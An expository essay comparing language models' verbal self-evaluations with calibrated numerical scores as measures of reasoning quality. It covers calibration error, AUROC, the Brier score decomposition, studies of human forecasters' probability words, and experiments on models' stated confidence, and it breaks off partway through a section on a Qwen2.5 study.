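# Qualitative self-evaluation and calibrated scores as measures of language models' reasoning quality

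## What it means to judge reasoning in words or in numbers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. On a problem that takes several operations, it can write intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides this process into a query, a reasoning trace made up of steps, and an answer.

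The same model can then judge what it has written, which is called self-evaluation. It can do this in words, by calling a step right or wrong, describing how sure it is, or explaining what went wrong. It can also give a numerical score. The score is calibrated if about 80% of the steps scored 80% turn out to be correct, and the same holds along the rest of the scale. Any model that can write can judge in words without extra data, whereas calibrating a score requires a record of earlier judgements with known outcomes. This raises the question of whether verbal judgements could replace calibrated scores.

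### One wrong step, judged in seven ways

A library has 4 shelves of 18 books. Readers borrow 25 books and return 10. The librarian then moves a third of the books on the shelves to a storeroom. How many does she move? Suppose a model writes:

1. The shelves hold 4 × 18 = 72 books.
2. After the loans, 72 − 25 = 47 books remain.
3. With the returns, there are 47 + 10 = 67 books.
4. A third of 67 is about 22, so she moves 22 books.

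Step 3 should give 57, and the answer should be 19. The table shows judgements that a system might obtain, with invented values.

| Judgement | Example | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Step 3 is incorrect." | The model writes it |
| Confidence label | "Fairly confident" | The model picks one of a fixed set of phrases |
| Critique | "47 + 10 is 57. Redo step 4 with 57." | The model writes it |
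| Stated percentage | "90%" | The model writes it |
| P(True) | 0.20 | A program reads the probability of the word "True" |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 3 of 10 | A program samples ten solutions and counts how many also end at 22 |
| Output of a trained grader | 0.08 | A model trained to score steps computes it |

The confidence a model states in writing may differ from the probability it assigns to "True". For example, a model can write "90%" next to a step and still give "True" a low probability when a program prompts it to judge whether that step is correct.

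A stated percentage can be classed as either words or a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count "I am 80% sure" as confidence in words because the model writes it as text. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, separate numeric statements like this from linguistic ones such as "I am not very sure". Their division suits this question better because a program can compare 80 with 70 without interpreting anything.

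To get P(True), the program asks the model whether the step is correct and, instead of letting it reply, reads the probabilities for the reply's first word. Some trained graders write a critique first and then produce a grade in the same way. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, in which raw scores of *a* for "yes" and *b* for "no" produce a grade of e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). For example, raw scores of 1.0 for "yes" and 2.4 for "no" give 0.20. Other graders map the problem and the steps so far to a number between 0 and 1 without writing a critique.

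Measuring agreement among repeated answers requires no judgement from the model. The idea, as Wang and Zhang explain it, is that a model that keeps arriving at the same answer is more likely to be right than one whose answers vary. This measure applies to the answer 22 and only indirectly to step 3.

### Validity, success and explanation

"Reasoning quality" covers at least three properties, so we have to settle which of them a judgement is about before asking whether the judgement is good.

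A step is valid if it contains no error, which in arithmetic means that the calculation is correct. Step 3 is invalid because its calculation is wrong. Validity is different from the chance that the attempt will succeed. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the common way to estimate that chance, which is to let a model continue from the partial solution *N* times, count the *K* continuations that reach the right answer, and take *K*/*N*. Since 67 is not divisible by 3, a model continuing from step 3 may notice the fraction of a book, go back and find the error. If five of eight continuations recover in this way, the estimated chance of success is 63%. That figure may be about right as a forecast of the attempt, but it is badly wrong as a judgement of step 3.

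Confusing the two can make graders worse at finding errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders on labels derived from eight continuations per step. A step counted as correct if even one continuation reached the right answer, so step 3 would have passed. On a benchmark where the task is to find the first wrong step, these graders averaged 40.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. A grader trained on fewer examples, with step labels from people, averaged 56.5.

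A valid step can also lead to a wrong answer. "25 + 10 = 35" is a true statement about the library, but a model that goes on to subtract 35 from 72 will fail. Models can also reach right answers through wrong steps. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the benchmark ProcessBench, in which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers to a set of olympiad-level problems contained an error in their steps.

The third property is whether the explanation is sound and useful to the reader. Suppose the trace had read, in full, "There are now 57 books on the shelves, so she moves 19." Everything in it is true and the answer is right, but a reader cannot see where 57 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier would call the step valid but incoherent. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add faithfulness, meaning the trace reflects the information the model relied on. They test this by altering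 a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes. A trace can pass this test and still be wrong, because the model may have relied on an error.

A critique can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a critique says "Step 3 is wrong, because returned books should be subtracted", it is right that the step is wrong, but a model that follows its reasoning will arrive at 37 books instead of 57. An experiment that checks only verdicts would count this critique as a success.

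### Three questions that often arrive as one

A comparison of "words" with "scores" can easily vary three things at once. For example, an experiment might compare a model's critique of its own solution with the calibrated scores of a separately trained grader. If the grader does better, we can't tell from the experiment whether that is because it outputs numbers, because it is a different model with different training, or because it was calibrated.

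A model's judgment of an answer depends partly on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) were markedly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

Whether a judgment is calibrated is a separate question from whether it is expressed in words or numbers. A percentage that a model types may not match how often the model is correct. Suppose a model typed "90%" beside 200 earlier steps, of which 120 were correct. Calibration would replace its next "90%" with 60%. Other numbers are not meant as probabilities. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a grader mark factuality from 1 to 5, where a 4 means mostly accurate with minor errors and does not imply any success rate.

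Verbal judgments can also be turned into numbers, and Wang and Zhang list three ways to do it: people assign a value to each phrase, a program learns the values from a small set of checked answers, or another model reads the phrase in context and assigns a value. The checked answers must be different from the ones used for testing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, first gave each label the accuracy they had observed for it, but judged this circular and switched to fixed values. Once "fairly confident" has been converted to 60%, however, the phrase is an input to a calibrated score rather than a replacement for one.

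### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the judged items into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct items in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of items in it:

ECE = Σ (items in bin ÷ all items) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|

Discrimination is the ability to score correct items above incorrect ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect item in which the correct item has the higher score. Ties count as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies, so AUROC is 0.5 for scores with no ranking ability and 1 for scores that rank perfectly.

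Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and two signals score them.

| Answers | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Five right | 60% | 95% |
| One right | 60% | 85% |
| One wrong | 60% | 95% |
| Three wrong | 60% | 85% |

Signal A puts every answer in one bin, where the average score and the share of correct answers are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. All 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5.

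Signal B has six answers at 95%, of which 83% are right, and four at 85%, of which 25% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 12 and 60 percentage points, and their weighted average is an ECE of 0.31. Yet in the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 15, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1, for an AUROC of 0.79.

By ECE alone, A scores better than B, even though A is useless. B is also easier to correct. Changing its 95% to 83% and its 85% to 25% would bring the ECE on these ten answers to zero without changing their order, so the AUROC would stay the same. Relabelling can't improve A in this way because A doesn't rank the answers. Partly for this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC to assess stated confidence and answer agreement, both of which may rank answers well even if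 their scales are distorted.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast in real data. They tested small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. Confidence labels converted to probabilities had an ECE of 0.037, while agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE of 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far the success rates of differently scored groups differ from the overall rate. It also had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171, where lower is better), which is the mean squared difference between score and outcome and reflects both calibration and resolution. The labels looked calibrated largely because their converted values stayed close to the overall success rate, as signal A's do.

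ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Ghosh and colleagues took their third signal from a classifier that uses the model's internal state as input. The signal's ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. A small difference in ECE between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

### What replacement would require

A critique can be valuable alongside a score, but to replace the score it would have to serve four functions.

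One use of judging reasoning is to rank alternatives. For a system that samples eight solutions and keeps the best, a measure only has to discriminate between better and worse solutions. Five confidence labels cannot fully rank eight solutions, because some solutions must share a label. A model can instead compare solutions in prose, though comparing every pair among eight takes 28 comparisons.

Words would also have to trigger a decision at a threshold, which makes the scale matter. Ghosh and colleagues gave their models one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering has a positive expected score only when *p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* above two thirds. Under that rule, a system using uncorrected signal B answers all ten questions and loses two points. With signal A, it passes on all ten and scores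 nothing. With corrected values for signal B, it answers six, gets five right and scores three points. A phrase such as "fairly confident" can guide this decision only if somebody knows whether it means a probability above or below two thirds.

Numbers are easier than words to combine over many steps. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and the chances are independent, the whole chain has a 36% chance of being right. There is no agreed rule for combining 20 steps marked "fairly confident". But multiplying even calibrated scores can give the wrong answer when the steps are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the success of two steps depends on one coin toss. A score of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%. The true chance that both succeed is 50% if both need heads,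 and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. Whether to multiply scores also depends on what they measure. Zhang and colleagues consider it acceptable to multiply scores for the validity of each step, but not forecasts of eventual success, since each forecast already covers the steps to come. For forecasts, they recommend using only the last score.

The remaining job is to guide repair, and a number gives too little information for that. A program can learn from a score of 0.08 on step 3 which step to redo, but not that 47 + 10 is 57.

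Interactive reasoning systems, in which a model acts, observes the result and plans its next action from it, need these jobs done during the run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of a flight-booking agent that must decide whether to complete a reservation or first ask about dates, budget or layovers. The agent must also rank flights and judge when booking is safe enough. Its plan may rest on several uncertain assumptions, and if a booking fails, it must work out which to revise. Lin and colleagues point out that a score for the finished run comes too late for any of this. Some agents already act on their own stated confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) describes one that monitors it during the run to trigger reflection, and another that uses it at the final step to decide whether to try again.

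## What a calibrated score can do that words cannot, and the reverse

An agent that acts on its own "80%" needs to be right about 80% of the time when it gives that figure. Checking this requires comparing many such figures with what happened, a problem weather forecasters faced long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would choose forecasts to score well instead of predicting the weather, and proposed a scoring method that removes the incentive to do so.

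### Grading a probability

In its modern form, the Brier score for one item is (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the score and *y* is 1 if the item turns out correct and 0 if it doesn't. The grade for a set of items is the average of their Brier scores, and lower is better. A step scored at 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Suppose a step has a chance *p* of being right. The expected cost of scoring it *c* is

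*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *c*, and the term before it is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected grade. At *p* = 0.7, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30.

Statisticians call a grading rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and some natural rules lack it. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between score and outcome, the honest 70% would incur an average penalty of 0.42 and the claim of 100% only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

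The proof shows only that a forecaster who knows *p* and wants a good score does best by reporting it. A language model not trained on such a score has no particular incentive to report *p*, and no scoring rule can supply information that the model lacks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, adds this incentive by using the Brier score as a training reward.

### Splitting the score into its parts

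A poor Brier score can come from a distorted scale or from an inability to tell good items from bad. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the items fall into groups that share a score, and

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (items in group ÷ all items) × (success rate of group − its score)²
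- Resolution = Σ (items in group ÷ all items) × (success rate of group − overall success rate)²
- Uncertainty = overall success rate × (1 − overall success rate)

Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so zero is best. Resolution is high when groups of items with different scores have very different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on the items and is largest when half of them are correct.

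The two invented signals from the discussion of calibration illustrate the terms. Signal A gave all ten answers 60%. Signal B gave 95% to six answers, of which five were right, and 85% to the other four, of which one was right.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B, as first scored | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| B, with 83% and 25% in place of 95% and 85% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

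Siegert shows that the terms are also differences between Brier scores. Reliability is the amount by which recalibration lowers the Brier score (0.31 − 0.16 for signal B), and resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated signal beats a constant forecast of the overall success rate (0.24 − 0.16). The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the same split exists for every proper scoring rule and that a better-informed forecast has better resolution.

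A forecaster's probabilities can be badly exaggerated and still distinguish wet periods from dry ones. In a series of 85 forecasts in Brier's data, it rained after half of those that put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and after 7% of those that put it below 20%.

The arithmetic for signal B doesn't require its two values to be numerals. If the model had written "certain" and "fairly confident" instead of 95% and 85%, a program could have used checked answers to map the phrases to 83% and 25% and reached the same 0.16. The two phrases would then beat a percentage that is always 60%. The format alone therefore doesn't settle whether words can serve as a score. Mapping corrects reliability, so the remaining question is how much resolution the labels have.

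### What a coarse label loses

Suppose a model says "likely" of equal numbers of steps whose true chances of being right are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The best single value for the label is their mean, 0.75. Scoring each step with its true probability gives an expected Brier score of 0.1725, and scoring all of them 0.75 gives 0.1875. The loss of 0.015 is the average squared distance of the three probabilities from their mean:

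(0.15² + 0² + 0.15²) ÷ 3 = 0.015

The label is perfectly calibrated, since 75% of "likely" steps are right. All of the loss is in resolution, so relabelling cannot recover it. Even a small increase of 0.015 can stop a decision rule from working. For example, a system that is meant to backtrack whenever a step's chance of being right falls below 0.70 should redo the 0.60 steps and keep the others. With only the label, it must treat all three kinds alike.

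This example assumes that the differences between 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 are real. Suppose instead that every step has a 75% chance of success and the model assigns the three scores at random. Their expected Brier score is 0.2025, and replacing them with "likely" improves it by 0.015. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the general rule that rounding scores to the mean within a group worsens the Brier score by twice the covariance between scores and outcomes, minus the variance of the scores. For uncorrected scores, the label and the scores do equally well when true success rates differ half as much as the scores do, for example when steps scored 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 succeed at rates of 0.675, 0.75 and 0.825.

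Recalibrating the finer scores would restore their advantage, but it takes data. With 100 checked steps per label, the estimated success rate of a label near 75% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Five labels need 500 checked steps for that precision, and estimating each value on a 101-value scale separately would take about 10,000. Siegert warns that using observed frequencies stops working when there are nearly as many distinct scores as items, and mentions fitting a smooth curve as an alternative. Coarse labels are therefore easier to calibrate when checked reasoning is scarce.

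### Rounding the forecasts of people

The largest test of whether fine distinctions carry information in practice used human forecasters. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date. They rounded each percentage to the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression would cover, then measured how much the Brier scores worsened.

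The coarsest version had two ranges, to match phrases like "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true. Another had three, for low, moderate and high confidence. Two versions had seven ranges, each based on a scale of probability words from US intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence's scale has narrow ranges near 0% and 100%, while the National Intelligence Council's has equal ranges. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament.

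| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven unequal ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| All | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

Using seven well-placed phrases instead of numbers worsened most forecasters' scores by less than 1%. The loss grows with skill, as the theory predicts, because forecasters with little information have little information to lose. The superforecasters' average losses overstate the typical loss, because their scores are already close to zero and even a small absolute change is a large percentage. Their median losses were 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. The researchers estimated that the average superforecaster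 could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

Precision didn't help with the most extreme forecasts. In the lowest and highest of the seven equal ranges (up to 14% and from 86%), rounding improved the median score across all forecasters by 0.5%. Under logarithmic scoring, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, it improved the median by 7.5%. Language models often state percentages in these ranges; in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 stated percentages were 90 or higher. We therefore can't assume that such percentages benefit from precision as human forecasts did elsewhere.

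The study also measures only the effect of rounding, since participants gave percentages rather than choosing phrases. Friedman and colleagues defend this by arguing that an analyst has to place a judgement on the number line before picking the right official phrase. That may be true of people following a table of definitions, but a language model can produce "fairly confident" without that step, so its phrases might carry more or less information than its rounded percentages would.

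### How people read probability words

Information can be lost a second time when a person reads the phrase the writer has chosen. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. In their written report to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance", which, according to Friedman and colleagues, Kennedy took to mean the odds were favourable.

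The same problem appears in experiments, under calmer conditions. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 53%. Readers who saw only the words averaged 32%. Printing the range in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%, while a link to the official table or a pop-up note helped much less.

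People attach different probabilities to the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities between 17% and 89%. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche counts as high. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO.

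This evidence weighs most heavily against showing a phrase to a person, or passing it to another model, without a definition. A program that converts one model's phrases using that model's own record needs no shared understanding, only that the model use each phrase consistently. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, individual people tend to interpret a phrase the same way each time but differ from one another, although some studies dispute that individuals are consistent.

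The main problem with assigning a fixed probability to a phrase is that its meaning can change with context. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event was common than when it was rare, and also when the consequences were severe. If a model's use of "likely" also shifts with the subject, a probability learned from school arithmetic will be wrong for olympiad problems. The meaning of a stated percentage can shift with context too, and people don't treat percentages as exact. About three quarters of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied were multiples of five.

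### Ten steps that are each "very likely"

Small differences between probabilities matter more when a conclusion depends on many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 90% per step, it is about 0.35. On the IPCC's scale, "very likely" starts at 90%, so the phrase describes every step in both cases, even though only the first solution is probably sound. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people on average took "very likely" to mean 84%, which is below the IPCC's threshold. Ten steps at 84% have only a 17% chance of all being right.

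Multiplying the figures is valid if each one is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, even when the steps aren't independent. For example, suppose two steps are both right if the same coin toss lands heads, and both wrong otherwise. The first step has a 50% chance of being right, and the second has a 100% chance given that the first is right, so the product is the correct 50%.

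Meeting this condition takes care when collecting data. In the library example, the model wrongly calculated that 67 books were on the shelves, then correctly divided 67 by 3. Marking the division either "right" or "wrong" would not help measure how often such steps are right after correct ones. The record should include only steps whose predecessors were right.

Multiplication also magnifies small errors in calibration. If steps scored at 95% are right 93% of the time, the true chance that ten such steps are all right is 48%, not 60%. Asking for the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything so far, avoids the multiplication. Hathidara defines an agent's confidence at each step this way.

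### When to doubt a step

A calibrated score can also be weighed against costs. Let *q* be the chance that a step is wrong, *D* the harm of disturbing a sound step and *E* the gain from repairing a faulty one. Intervening brings an average benefit of *qE* − (1 − *q*)*D*, which is positive when

*q* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *E*)

If the harm and the gain are equal, the system should intervene only when the step is more likely wrong than right. If the harm *D* is 3 and the gain *E* is 7, it should intervene when the chance of error is above 30%, which is the rule "backtrack below 0.70". For the three kinds of "likely" step, intervening then gains 1.0 on average at 0.60, loses 0.5 at 0.75 and loses 2.0 at 0.90. A system with the exact probabilities intervenes only at 0.60. A system with only the label would lose an average of 0.5 each time it intervened on a "likely" step, so it never does and misses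 the gain at 0.60.

A score also remains usable when the consequences of a mistake change. A mistake in a flight booking matters more if the ticket is non-refundable, so a program can lower its threshold for checking that booking without asking the model for a new judgement. A verdict such as "this step looks right" already has a threshold built in that the system's designer cannot see or change.

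All of this requires a score that is both calibrated and informative. Signal A and uncorrected signal B each lack one of these properties, so a threshold led to the same choice for all ten answers in both cases. Ten phrases, used well and with known success rates, would be more useful than either signal.

### What a critique adds

An explanation can also lower the threshold by making a repair more likely to work, which raises the gain *E*. Suppose a successful repair is worth 7, but a model that knows only that step 3 has a low score fixes it half the time. *E* is then 3.5 and the threshold rises from 30% to 46%, so a step with a 40% chance of error is no longer worth redoing. If the critique "47 + 10 is 57" makes the repair succeed every time, the threshold falls back to 30% and the step is worth redoing, although its chance of error is still 40%.

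A critique can also show different causes of doubt that would produce the same score. Two steps may both score 60%, one because the question is ambiguous and the other because the arithmetic is hard. Asking the user would help with the ambiguity, and recalculating with the arithmetic. Ulmer and colleagues describe a related division between uncertainty from ambiguous or noisy data and uncertainty from a model's lack of knowledge. A system could report a number for each source of doubt, but somebody would have to list the sources beforehand, whereas a critique can include one that nobody anticipated.

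Ulmer and colleagues also see an advantage in vague words when no precise probability is available. Many foreign-policy analysts have likewise defended verbal estimates, arguing that world politics is too complex for percentages. The rounding study weakens this argument, since the percentages carried information even in that field. The argument is stronger for a model whose percentages are mostly noise, because false precision can then make decisions worse.

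Acting on a critique assumes that the critique is correct. A model that got 47 + 10 wrong when solving the problem may get it wrong again when checking, or may fault a sound step and abandon a right answer. Suppose persuasive but mistaken critiques double the harm done to sound steps, from 3 to 6. Even if every genuine repair succeeds, the threshold is then 6 ÷ 13, or 46%, the same as with no critique and a repair rate of one half. Whether critiques are worth acting on therefore depends on how often they are right, which can't be determined from the wording of a single critique.

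## Experiments that ask for confidence in words and in numbers

A direct way to compare words with numbers is to ask one model for both on the same questions. A difference between the formats then can't come from a better grader or easier questions. It could still come from the wording of the requests, which can change a model's confidence by itself. It could also come partly from the number someone assigns to a word like "likely" so that a program can compute its calibration error. These experiments mostly compare labels with percentages for finished answers, so they don't show whether a written critique is better than either.

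### An early comparison

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions.

The main finding was that these models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. All five models had been trained on human feedback, which tends to distort those probabilities. However, many of the models did not give users access to token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one. Strictly, they found that stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among repeated answers.

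The researchers also compared probabilities that the models wrote as numbers with labels the models chose from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the labels to probabilities in two ways. The first used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they associated with each phrase. The second used the accuracy of answers given each label on four fifths of the questions, and they tested it on the rest. The table gives the results for GPT-4. The Brier scores were calculated after temperature scaling, which corrects all of a signal's values with a single fitted parameter.

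| GPT-4's confidence signal | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | Brier, TriviaQA | Brier, SciQ | Brier, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 | 0.077 | 0.186 | 0.362 |
| Stated number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.227 |
| Label, survey values | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 | 0.086 | 0.170 | 0.228 |
| Label, fitted values | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.088 | 0.172 | 0.212 |

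On SciQ and TruthfulQA, labels with fitted values had a far lower ECE than stated numbers, but only the labels had been fitted using checked answers. The Brier scores are a fairer comparison because every signal had received some correction. These scores are close, with numbers slightly ahead on two datasets and fitted labels slightly ahead on the third. Tian and colleagues concluded that models express uncertainty in numbers as well as or better than in words. For GPT-4, the data also support the view that a short list of labels works nearly as well as numbers.

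Better calibration did not always make the confidence scores more informative. On the trivia questions, Claude 1 had a lower ECE with stated numbers than with agreement (0.049 against 0.074), but a worse Brier score (0.160 against 0.117). Asking GPT-4 for four guesses, each with a probability, cut its ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056, but its Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.185. The researchers tested factual recall and left open whether their results would hold for reasoning.

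### Six models rate every option

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion).

The researchers presented each of a question's four options in turn as the answer and measured the model's confidence in it as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high". They gave the labels equally spaced values of 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 and 100%. They also varied where the answer appeared, placing it either in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The table shows averages over the six models.

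| Measure and setting | P(True) | Percentage | Seven labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, before instruction tuning | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| ECE, after tuning, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| ECE, after tuning, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |
| Brier score, after tuning, model's turn | 0.297 | 0.547 | 0.433 |
| Brier score, after tuning, user's turn | 0.208 | 0.352 | 0.181 |

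When the answer appeared in the model's turn, P(True) had the lowest ECE for five of the six models, and labels had a lower ECE than percentages for five of the six. But every format in this position had a worse ECE and Brier score, on average, than a constant rating of 25% would have had. Each question contributed one correct option and three wrong ones, so the constant rating would have had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875.

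Tian and colleagues had found stated percentages better calibrated than P(True) for GPT-3.5, the one model on which they report both, although they had to estimate P(True) from samples. Part of the disagreement may come from having the model rate every option instead of only its chosen answer. A model that always writes "90%" has an ECE of 0 if it rates only its chosen answers and 90% of them are correct. If it rates all four options, one of which is correct, its ECE is 0.65. Rating only chosen answers can therefore hide saturation, where nearly all stated confidences are at the top of the scale.

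The equal spacing of the labels may also have made them look better calibrated. Suppose a model would write "95%" for a set of answers in one format and "high" in the other, and that a quarter of the answers are correct. The percentage would have an ECE of 0.70, while "high", which counts as 83%, would have an ECE of 0.58 despite carrying the same information. That difference of 0.12 is about as large as the average gap of 0.11 between labels and percentages in the experiment. The mapping can also raise the ECE of labels, because "very high" counts as 100% and would have an ECE of 0.75 on the same answers. The net effect depends on how often a model chooses each label.

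The lower ECE of labels is therefore weak evidence that words are better than percentages. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on how labels are mapped to numbers. A better test would fit the value of each label and each percentage on a separate set of checked answers, or compare how well the two formats rank answers.

### The same answer from the model or from the user

Moving an answer from the user's message to the model's turn worsened the average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for labels. The mapping from labels to numbers was the same in both positions, so it cannot explain why the labels' calibration got worse. Average confidence rose by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for labels. On the label scale, 27 points is a little over one and a half steps, roughly from "medium" to between "somewhat high" and "high".

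Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. The researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, so in most cases the model had not chosen the answer there, and the bias therefore concerns apparent authorship. The wording of the requests also differed slightly ("your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other), so position may not account for the whole effect.

The confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because exactly one is correct. Depending on the format, the average total was about 198% to 315% when the options were in the model's turn and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. Moving the options to the user's turn therefore reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. A system that uses self-evaluation can make this change simply by pasting the model's answer into a new request.

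With the answer in the user's turn, labels had an average Brier score of 0.181, the only average among the tuned models that beats the constant 25%. Scores ranged widely, from 0.35 for the larger Llama model to 0.06 for both Qwen3 models. A score of 0.06 would mean that seven labels removed about two thirds of the uncertainty about which options were correct. That score needs confirmation for the smaller Qwen3 model. It answered 73% of the questions correctly, so giving its chosen option 100% and the others 0% would produce a Brier score of 0.135. Its labels therefore appear to contain more information than its answers. Still, the range of scores suggests that the usefulness of labels depends heavily on the model.

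The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a stronger commercial model, where the ECE worsened by 0.077 for P(True), 0.087 for percentages and 0.113 for verbal labels. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems and the only reasoning task in the study, P(True) was slightly more sensitive to apparent authorship than verbal labels were. The average increase there was 0.142 for P(True), 0.139 for labels and 0.080 for percentages, but it was 0.02 or less in every format for the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models.

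### When nearly every percentage is high

The study of Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues includes more reasoning questions. Three of its six question sets test factual recall, and the other three consist of school arithmetic and competition mathematics. The researchers asked five models 500 questions from each set. The models expressed their confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass under a rule that penalized wrong answers.

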